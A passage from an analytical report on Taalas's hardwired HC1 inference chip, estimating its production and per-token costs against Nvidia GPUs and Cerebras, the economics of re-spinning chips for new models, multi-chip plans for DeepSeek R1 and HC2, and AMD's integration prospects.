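A twentieth of those amounts is $17,500 to $22,500. Whether Taalas can build a ten-card server for that much depends on costs it has not published, but a rough estimate is possible:

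1. dust42, a commenter on Hacker News, puts 6-nanometre silicon at about 20 cents per square millimetre. HC1's 815 square millimetres would then cost $163.
2. Large chips often have defects. If only half of them work, each usable chip costs about $330.
3. Packaging, testing and a circuit board might add $300, for a total of about $630 per card, or $6,300 for ten.
4. A server with two processors, memory and power supplies might cost $10,000.

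The total is about $16,300, most of it for the ordinary server rather than the HC1 chips. Every input except the chip's area is an assumption, and the price of the silicon comes from an anonymous estimate. But doubling the cost of the cards would raise the total only to $22,600, so Taalas's claim is believable with Cerebras as the baseline.

The cost claim could also fit Nvidia if it refers to the price a customer pays. Assuming an eight-GPU H200 server sells for $300,000, a twentieth of that would be $15,000. But the sale price includes Nvidia's large profit margin, so it is a poor guide to what the server costs to build. It is therefore harder to tell which rival product is meant from the cost claim than from the power claim.

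### The price of a million tokens

AI providers usually charge by the million tokens. For HC1, the figure in circulation is $0.0075 per million. The Kaitchup, a newsletter whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, gives this figure without explaining the calculation. It credits the trade publication EE Times with the hardware details, and the figure may come from there too.

The number is probably an estimate of what the tokens cost Taalas, not a price it charges customers. heise wrote in February that Taalas had not announced a price for HC1. The Next Platform, which published a Taalas chart with costs per token, also did not yet know what the company would charge.

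A production cost of $0.0075 per million tokens is plausible if the chips are busy. A ten-card server running at full speed all year would generate about 5.3 trillion tokens, which would bring in about $40,000 at that price. That would cover the server in the estimate above, about $2,200 of electricity, and a fair amount for space, staff and repairs. If customers used only a quarter of the capacity, revenue would fall to about $10,000 a year, and the server would take about two years to pay for itself.

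The Kaitchup compared the $0.0075 figure with the $0.10 per million tokens that Cerebras charged for Llama 3.1 8B on 20 February 2026, and concluded that HC1 was 13 times cheaper. If $0.0075 is a production cost, that conclusion compares a cost with a price. Cerebras's price has to cover its hardware, unused capacity, staff and profit, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it is production cost.

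The cost on GPUs depends mostly on batching. The table below assumes that an H200 rents for $3 an hour and a B200 for $5, and that both are busy all the time. Rental prices vary a lot between providers, and a different rate would change the results in proportion.

| System | Dollars per million tokens | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| HC1 | 0.0075 | Probably Taalas's production cost |
| B200, full batch | 0.043 | Calculated from an assumed rent |
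| H200, full batch | 0.048 | Calculated from an assumed rent |
| Cerebras | 0.10 | Selling price in February 2026 |
| H200, one user | 3.62 | Calculated from an assumed rent |
| B200, one user | 3.93 | Calculated from an assumed rent |

A heavily used GPU would cost about six times as much per token as HC1, and a GPU serving one person about 500 times as much. The difference in production costs is probably less than sixfold, because the GPU's rental price includes the rental company's profit.

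A company that owns its GPUs would pay less. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs MI325X Performance per Dollar* puts the owner's cost of running Llama 3.3 70B on an H100 at $0.18 per million tokens when each user gets 38 tokens per second. That model has almost nine times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, so the smaller model might cost about 2 cents per million tokens. HC1's cost advantage would then be a little under three times, close to the difference in energy per token between its card and a fully batched B200.

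#### Paying for speed

GPU costs are this low only at modest speeds. On the H100, raising each user's speed from 38 to 58 tokens per second increases the cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per million tokens. In another configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from about 25 tokens per second to 260 cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The GPU's hourly cost stays the same, so each token costs about 30 times as much. HC1's owner doesn't have to choose between speed and low cost, which is a larger economic advantage than the chip's cost at full load.

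That advantage may not lower customers' bills much. Prices depend on what people will pay, and many will pay extra for speed. Xie and colleagues report that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was supposed to be 2.5 times as fast. That version accounted for 80% of SemiAnalysis's spending on AI in April 2026. By mid-May, it was only about 1.75 times as fast as the normal version. If AMD sells access to chips like HC1, it could charge more per token than GPU services do and still find buyers, even if the tokens cost very little to produce.

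### The cost of replacing the model

All of these costs assume that people keep using Llama 3.1 8B. An HC1 card is worthless once they stop, so the cost of each new model has to be spread over the tokens that its chips generate while people still want it:

cost per token = (fixed cost of the new version + cost of the cards) ÷ tokens generated during their useful life

Taalas has not published the fixed cost. Kharya, its vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. At that ratio, chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million. The comparison matters mainly to the company that paid for the training, because someone who downloads an open model for free has no training cost to compare with the cost of the chips.

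Andreas Olofsson, chief executive of the chip company Zero ASIC, said that sending a complete custom chip design to the factory might cost $10 million, according to an EE Times article that a user copied to the forum SemiWiki. Taalas changes only two metal layers for each model, so it should pay much less, although it also has to prepare and test every new version.

The example below uses these assumptions:

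- The fixed cost per model is $1 million or $10 million.
- The operator buys 1,000 cards at $630 each, as in the estimate above.
- The cards run at half their capacity on average, or 8,480 tokens per second each.
- The operator reuses the servers for the next model.

In three months, the 1,000 cards would generate about 67 trillion tokens. In three years, they would generate about 800 trillion.

| Useful life of the model | Cost per million tokens, $1 million fixed cost | Cost per million tokens, $10 million fixed cost |
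|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 cents | 15.9 cents |
| 1 year | 0.6 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 3 years | 0.2 cents | 1.3 cents |

Servers and electricity would add only about 0.2 cents. A rented GPU that is also busy only half the time would cost about 9 cents per million tokens, twice its cost at full load. The HC1 cards would become cheaper than the GPU in less than a month if the fixed cost were $1 million, and in five to six months if it were $10 million.

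The number of cards matters as much as the length of time. If the operator bought 10,000 cards and kept them equally busy, even the $10 million version would cost only 2.4 cents per million tokens after three months. With 100 cards, the $1 million version would cost 15.9 cents. The Next Platform imagines orders of a few hundred thousand to a few million chips, at which scale $10 million would add no more than about $50 to each card's cost. Such orders would make sense only for a model with a huge number of users.

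#### How long do people keep a model?

Critics of the design doubt that a model stays useful long enough. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* points out that new models arrive almost every month. It quotes The Register's warning to buyers, "You better really love that model". In February, heise questioned whether making new chips for every model could be economical at scale.

Taalas answers that replacing the chip is quick and cheap because it involves changing two layers and takes about two months. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026), Bajic said the economics work if customers keep a model for roughly three months or more. He pointed to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model that still had substantial commercial use, and to the complaints when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

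In the example with 1,000 cards, three months would be enough to beat the half-used GPU if the fixed cost were below about $5 million. So Bajic's minimum is reasonable for a large operator, provided that changing two layers is much cheaper than making a whole new chip. But the three months start only when the cards are running, and making them takes two months, so a model has to stay in demand for at least five months after its release.

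Some models stay in use that long. Cerebras was still selling access to Llama 3.1 8B 19 months after Meta released it. Companies often use small models like this for routine jobs, such as sorting messages or extracting names from documents. By contrast, SemiAnalysis had dropped GLM-5.1 from its main benchmark by August 2026 because the model was a generation behind.

Choosing a model is also risky, because an operator has to order the chips before knowing how popular the model will be or how soon a better one will appear. According to The Next Web, the likely customers are large AI developers and companies that run models for others. The choice is less risky for developers, because they know their own release plans and can decide how long to keep offering an old model.

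Taalas initially took on this risk itself by running HC1 as an online service, so developers could try the chip without buying hardware. According to TBPN Digest, the company wanted to use the service to attract customers and prove that it could produce new versions quickly before seeking contracts with the largest cloud companies. If a model fell out of use, those early users would have to switch to another service, while Taalas would be left with the cards.

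## Larger models and newer Taalas chips

The multiples of 48 and 74 come from a model with eight billion weights, while many open models in use in late 2026 have about a hundred times as many. For a model that large, Taalas has given only a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for one user on DeepSeek R1, which would be roughly 40 times as fast as Nvidia's B200 in outside tests. As of early December 2026, neither Taalas nor AMD appears to have published a measured speed for any model with more than eight billion weights.

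### Spreading a model over many chips

To run a model that doesn't fit on one chip, Taalas plans to divide the layers among several chips and connect them in a line. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism. If a model with 60 layers runs on 30 chips, each token of an answer takes the following route:

1. The first chip turns the previous token into a list of numbers and runs the list through layers 1 and 2.
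2. It sends the result to the second chip, which runs layers 3 and 4.
3. The list continues down the line until the 30th chip produces the new token.
4. The new token goes back to the first chip, and the cycle starts again.

Each chip keeps the weights and KV cache for its own layers, so only the list moves between chips. In DeepSeek R1, the list contains 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. At 12,000 tokens per second, each link would carry about 172 megabytes per second for one user. This is less than 1% of what a modern PCI Express slot, the standard connector for cards in a server, can transfer. The Next Platform also says that PCI Express is fast enough.

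The delay matters more than the amount of data. Even a tiny transfer takes perhaps one microsecond between two cards in a server, and longer between servers. The next chip can't start without the list, and the first chip can't start on the next token until the last chip has finished. So every link adds its delay to every token:

time per token = layers × time per layer + links × delay per link

While one chip in a line of 30 works on a user's token, the other 29 can work on tokens for other users. The line could therefore serve about 30 users at full speed if it had enough memory for their caches.

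### The DeepSeek R1 simulation

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, in January 2025. The Kaitchup lists Taalas's figures for R1, about 12,000 tokens per second per user and 7.6 cents per million tokens, and labels them "Simulation".

Neither number is in Bajic's February post. Both probably come from an interview with EE Times. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, quotes Bajic as telling EE Times that the model would need 30 "incremental tape-outs", meaning 30 versions of the chip with different weights. Wccftech's *This New AI Chipmaker Taalas Hard Wires AI Models Into Silicon* also mentions 30 chips, but says Taalas had "already done this", when Taalas had only simulated it.

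Each of the 30 chips would have to hold about 22 billion weights, nearly three times as many as HC1 holds, so the simulation must describe a later chip. Thirty chips also fits R1's structure, in which 58 of the 61 layers have about 11.5 billion weights each. Two of these layers per chip would fill 29 chips, and a 30th could hold the three small layers and the vocabulary tables. Taalas has not confirmed this layout. The Next Platform guessed about 35 chips, which is close to the 34 needed at 20 billion weights per chip.

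Taalas has not said what text length, link delay or number of users it assumed, but the formula above gives a rough idea of how fast the chips would have to be. HC1 takes about 1.84 microseconds per layer on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for R1, with its 61 layers and 30 links, using this time per layer and half of it.

| Time per layer (microseconds) | Delay per link (microseconds) | Time per token (microseconds) | Tokens per second per user |
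|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84, as on HC1 | 0 | 112 | 8,900 |
| 1.84, as on HC1 | 1 | 142 | 7,000 |
| 1.84, as on HC1 | 5 | 262 | 3,800 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 86 | 11,600 |
| 0.92 | 5 | 206 | 4,900 |

To reach 12,000 tokens per second, the new chips would have to process each layer about twice as fast as HC1 and pass on the results with very little delay. R1's layers are more complicated than Llama's, so even matching HC1's speed per layer is not guaranteed. Speculative decoding could make up some of the difference.

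#### Compared with Nvidia's GPUs

According to The Next Platform, Taalas used the B200 as its baseline for R1, as it had for Llama. The article shows the results in charts, but its text doesn't give the B200's speed. Independent tests are a better basis for calculating how many times faster Taalas chips are.

In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, B200s with 4-bit weights reached 300 tokens per second per user at the 1k/1k lengths. One B200 can't hold the model, so this is the speed of several GPUs working together. The table compares the simulation with this result and two others. One is from the TileRT test on eight B200s, which used GLM-5, a slightly larger model. The other is from Jalapeño, an OpenAI chip that SemiAnalysis saw running R1 without speculative decoding.

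| System | Model | Tokens per second per user | Simulated Taalas speed as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200s with conventional software | DeepSeek R1 | 300 | 40 |
| Eight B200s with TileRT | GLM-5 | 494 | 24 |
| Jalapeño | DeepSeek R1 | over 700 | up to 17 |

So on paper, much of the advantage over the B200 carries over to a model 84 times as large. Even if the links were slow and the layers ran no faster than HC1's, the 3,800 tokens per second in the earlier table would still be almost 13 times the B200's speed.

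B200s run R1 almost as fast as the single B200 in Taalas's chart ran Llama 3.1 8B because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), DeepSeek V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. With 4-bit weights, the GPUs read about 18.5 gigabytes per token, compared with 16 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits.

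A GPU can leave the unused experts in memory, where storage is relatively cheap. Taalas has to build circuits for all 671 billion weights, even though any one token uses less than 6% of them. But the GPU's advantage shrinks as it serves more users. Aleph Alpha points out that different requests need different experts, so a GPU processing a large batch may have to load almost the whole model.

#### What 7.6 cents would buy

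The simulated cost per token is ten times the $0.0075 per million tokens quoted for HC1, although the system has 30 times as many chips. If each card costs as much to own and run as an HC1 card, the 30 cards would have to generate about 50,000 tokens per second in total to match the simulated cost. That is enough to serve about four users at once at 12,000 tokens per second each. The simulated cost may therefore be based on several users sharing the system, though Taalas has not said so.

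SemiAnalysis calculated what B200s cost their owner on R1, again with 4-bit weights and the 1k/1k lengths.

| System | Tokens per second per user | Cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 25 | 4.4 |
| B200 | 75 | 7.8 |
| B200 | 150 | 93 |
| B200 | 250 | 281 |
| Taalas, simulated | 12,000 | 7.6 |

At the same price, a B200 gives each user 75 tokens per second, while Taalas's simulated system would give 12,000. But a company that doesn't care about speed could run R1 more cheaply on B200s, at 4.4 cents. HC1's cost advantage over a heavily used GPU would therefore disappear on the larger model.

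The difference between 4.4 and 7.6 cents is too small to rely on. A similar comparison, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, divides the cost by prompt and answer tokens together. If the B200 figure here was calculated the same way, the B200's cost per answer token would be roughly twice as high, and the two systems would cost about the same for slow work.

### HC2 and the 50-chip estimate

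HC2 is Taalas's second chip generation. Bajic's post promises higher density, faster execution and standard 4-bit floating-point weights, which should limit the loss of quality. Kharya told The Next Platform that the next generation could hold up to 20 billion weights per chip. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need

1,000 billion ÷ 20 billion = 50 chips

Kharya also said that "trillions" of weights would take only a few tens of chips. That is optimistic at this density, since the largest open models need considerably more chips, as this table shows. The size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI.

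| Model size | Chips at 8 billion weights each (HC1) | Chips at 20 billion weights each (HC2) |
|---|---|---|
| 671 billion (DeepSeek R1) | 84 | 34 |
| 1 trillion | 125 | 50 |
| 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 200 | 80 |
| 2.8 trillion | 350 | 140 |

ServerNews, citing The Register, compares the 50 HC2 chips with Nvidia's Groq-based system, which would need several dozen GPUs and at least 2,000 Groq chips for the same trillion weights. Each Groq chip holds 500 megabytes, so 2,000 would be needed if each weight took 8 bits. With 4-bit weights, as on HC2, 1,000 would be enough. That is still far more than 50, but unlike the HC2 chips, the Groq chips can load another model.

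#### Memory for users' text

The division counts only weights, but the chips also need room for the KV cache.

DeepSeek R1 stores its cache compactly, at about 70 kilobytes per token with 16-bit numbers. HC1 appears to have room for about 0.8 gigabytes of cache, judging by the 6,144-token limit of Taalas's service. If each of the 30 chips in the simulation had that much, together they could hold about 24 gigabytes, enough for about 170 users in the 1k/1k test but only two users with 128,000-token conversations. At most two of the 30 chips would then be working at any moment, so each token would cost far more.

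DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. To offer this on hardwired chips, an operator would have to add chips just for memory or store the cache elsewhere. Taalas has not published how much SRAM HC2 will have.

#### Thirty designs instead of one

Each chip in the line holds different layers, so Taalas has to make a different version for each position. Bajic told EE Times that these versions would be "pretty cheap" because each needs only two new masks. R1 would need 60 masks, and a model with 50 chips would need 100.

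Another risk, according to ServeTheHome, is that one design comes back from the factory with a fault and all the other finished chips have to wait for its replacement. If each design has a 98% chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them work is 55% for 30 designs and 36% for 50.

In arguing for such a system, Bajic assumes that the customer commits to the model for a year. In another interview, he gave three months as a rough minimum. The longer period seems more realistic for 30 chips, but DeepSeek updated R1 after four months, and a buyer who wanted the new weights in full would have had to replace all 30 chips.

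### What had appeared by December 2026

Accounts of Taalas's February plans differ somewhat. Bajic wrote that the second model would be a mid-sized reasoning model on HC1 and that HC2 would follow in winter with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The Next Platform reported that a "Llama 3.1 model with 20 billion parameters" would come by summer. Meta never released Llama 3.1 in that size, and 20 billion weights would need three HC1 chips, so The Next Platform may have combined the mid-sized model with the capacity of HC2. In August, ServerNews wrote that HC2 was due in summer, which contradicts Bajic's timetable.

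| Plan in February 2026 | Expected | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized reasoning model on HC1 | In Taalas's labs in spring, in its online service soon afterwards | No sign of a release |
| Model with 20 billion weights | Summer, according to The Next Platform | No sign of a release |
| Frontier model on HC2 | End of the year (The Next Platform) or winter (Bajic) | No sign of a release, but winter has only begun |

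The evidence for the first two rows is indirect. When AMD announced the purchase in August, 권 wrote that Taalas had developed a chip for the small Llama 3.1 model and was preparing products for large ones. ServeTheHome still described the HC1 demonstrator as the company's current hardware and called turning it into shipping products the biggest open question. Manohararajah and Thangarasa were still using the Llama figure of 17,000 tokens per second in November. Taalas may have had the second model working in its labs without announcing it, especially while negotiating a sale.

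If the mid-sized model did miss its date, that would be a reason to doubt Taalas's two-month claim.

### Combining Taalas chips with AMD's GPUs

AMD plans to develop complete systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct data-centre GPUs. 박 repeated this plan when the purchase closed in November, without naming a product or a date. Three days later, LeMagIT reported in *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) that it was still unknown how AMD would fit the technology into its range.

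AMD may not sell anything like HC1. Futurum does not assume the HC1 line will continue in its current form, and suggests that AMD might hardwire only part of a GPU for a particular customer. AMD also agreed in July to build Cerebras's chips into its systems, which gives it another way to offer very fast answers.

#### GPUs for the prompt, Taalas chips for the answer

XPU.pub suggests that GPUs could handle prefill and Taalas chips could handle decode. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, which GPUs are good at. The GPUs would process the prompt and send the finished KV cache to the Taalas chips, which would write the answer. HC2's standard 4-bit format should help, because the GPUs could run a copy of the model with the same weights.

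Other chip designers favour the same separation. *RPU* (2026), a paper that proposes a different chip for fast decode, treats it as the first step towards low latency. On a Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights, the paper reports up to 45.3 times lower latency than an H100 system with the same power budget. Like Taalas's R1 figure, this comes from a simulation.

XPU.pub expects the combination to be much faster than GPUs alone, but perhaps slower than a system made only of Taalas chips. The speedup a user would notice depends on the length of the prompt. The next table uses the B200's 300 tokens per second and Taalas's simulated 12,000 for a 1,000-token answer. It assumes the GPUs need 0.2 seconds to process a short prompt and 5 seconds for a very long one, and it ignores the time to move the cache.

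| Prompt | GPUs alone (seconds) | GPUs and Taalas chips (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.5 | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Very long | 8.3 | 5.1 | 1.6 times |

The Taalas chips generate text 40 times as fast in both rows, but they can't shorten the time the GPUs take to process the prompt. A coding agent that sends long files to the model would therefore speed up much less than one that sends short questions and gets long answers.

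#### Hardwiring only the experts

Harold describes another division, proposed by the Chinese industry commentator Yao Jinxin. Hardwired chips would hold only the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and programmable chips would handle the KV cache and everything else that changes. Harold expects the final division to differ but thinks the principle is sound.

This would solve the memory problem, because the cache could stay in the GPUs' HBM, but it would add many more transfers. Each of R1's 58 expert layers would need one transfer to the hardwired chips and one back, or 116 per token. At five microseconds each, the transfers alone would take 580 microseconds and limit the system to about 1,700 tokens per second. That is less than six times the B200's 300 tokens per second in the SemiAnalysis tests.

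An AMD system with Taalas chips would compete with Nvidia's combination of Rubin GPUs and Groq 3 LPX, not with an H200 or B200 alone. If AMD's system reached the simulated 12,000 tokens per second and Nvidia's reached 1,000 on the same model, AMD's would be 12 times as fast.
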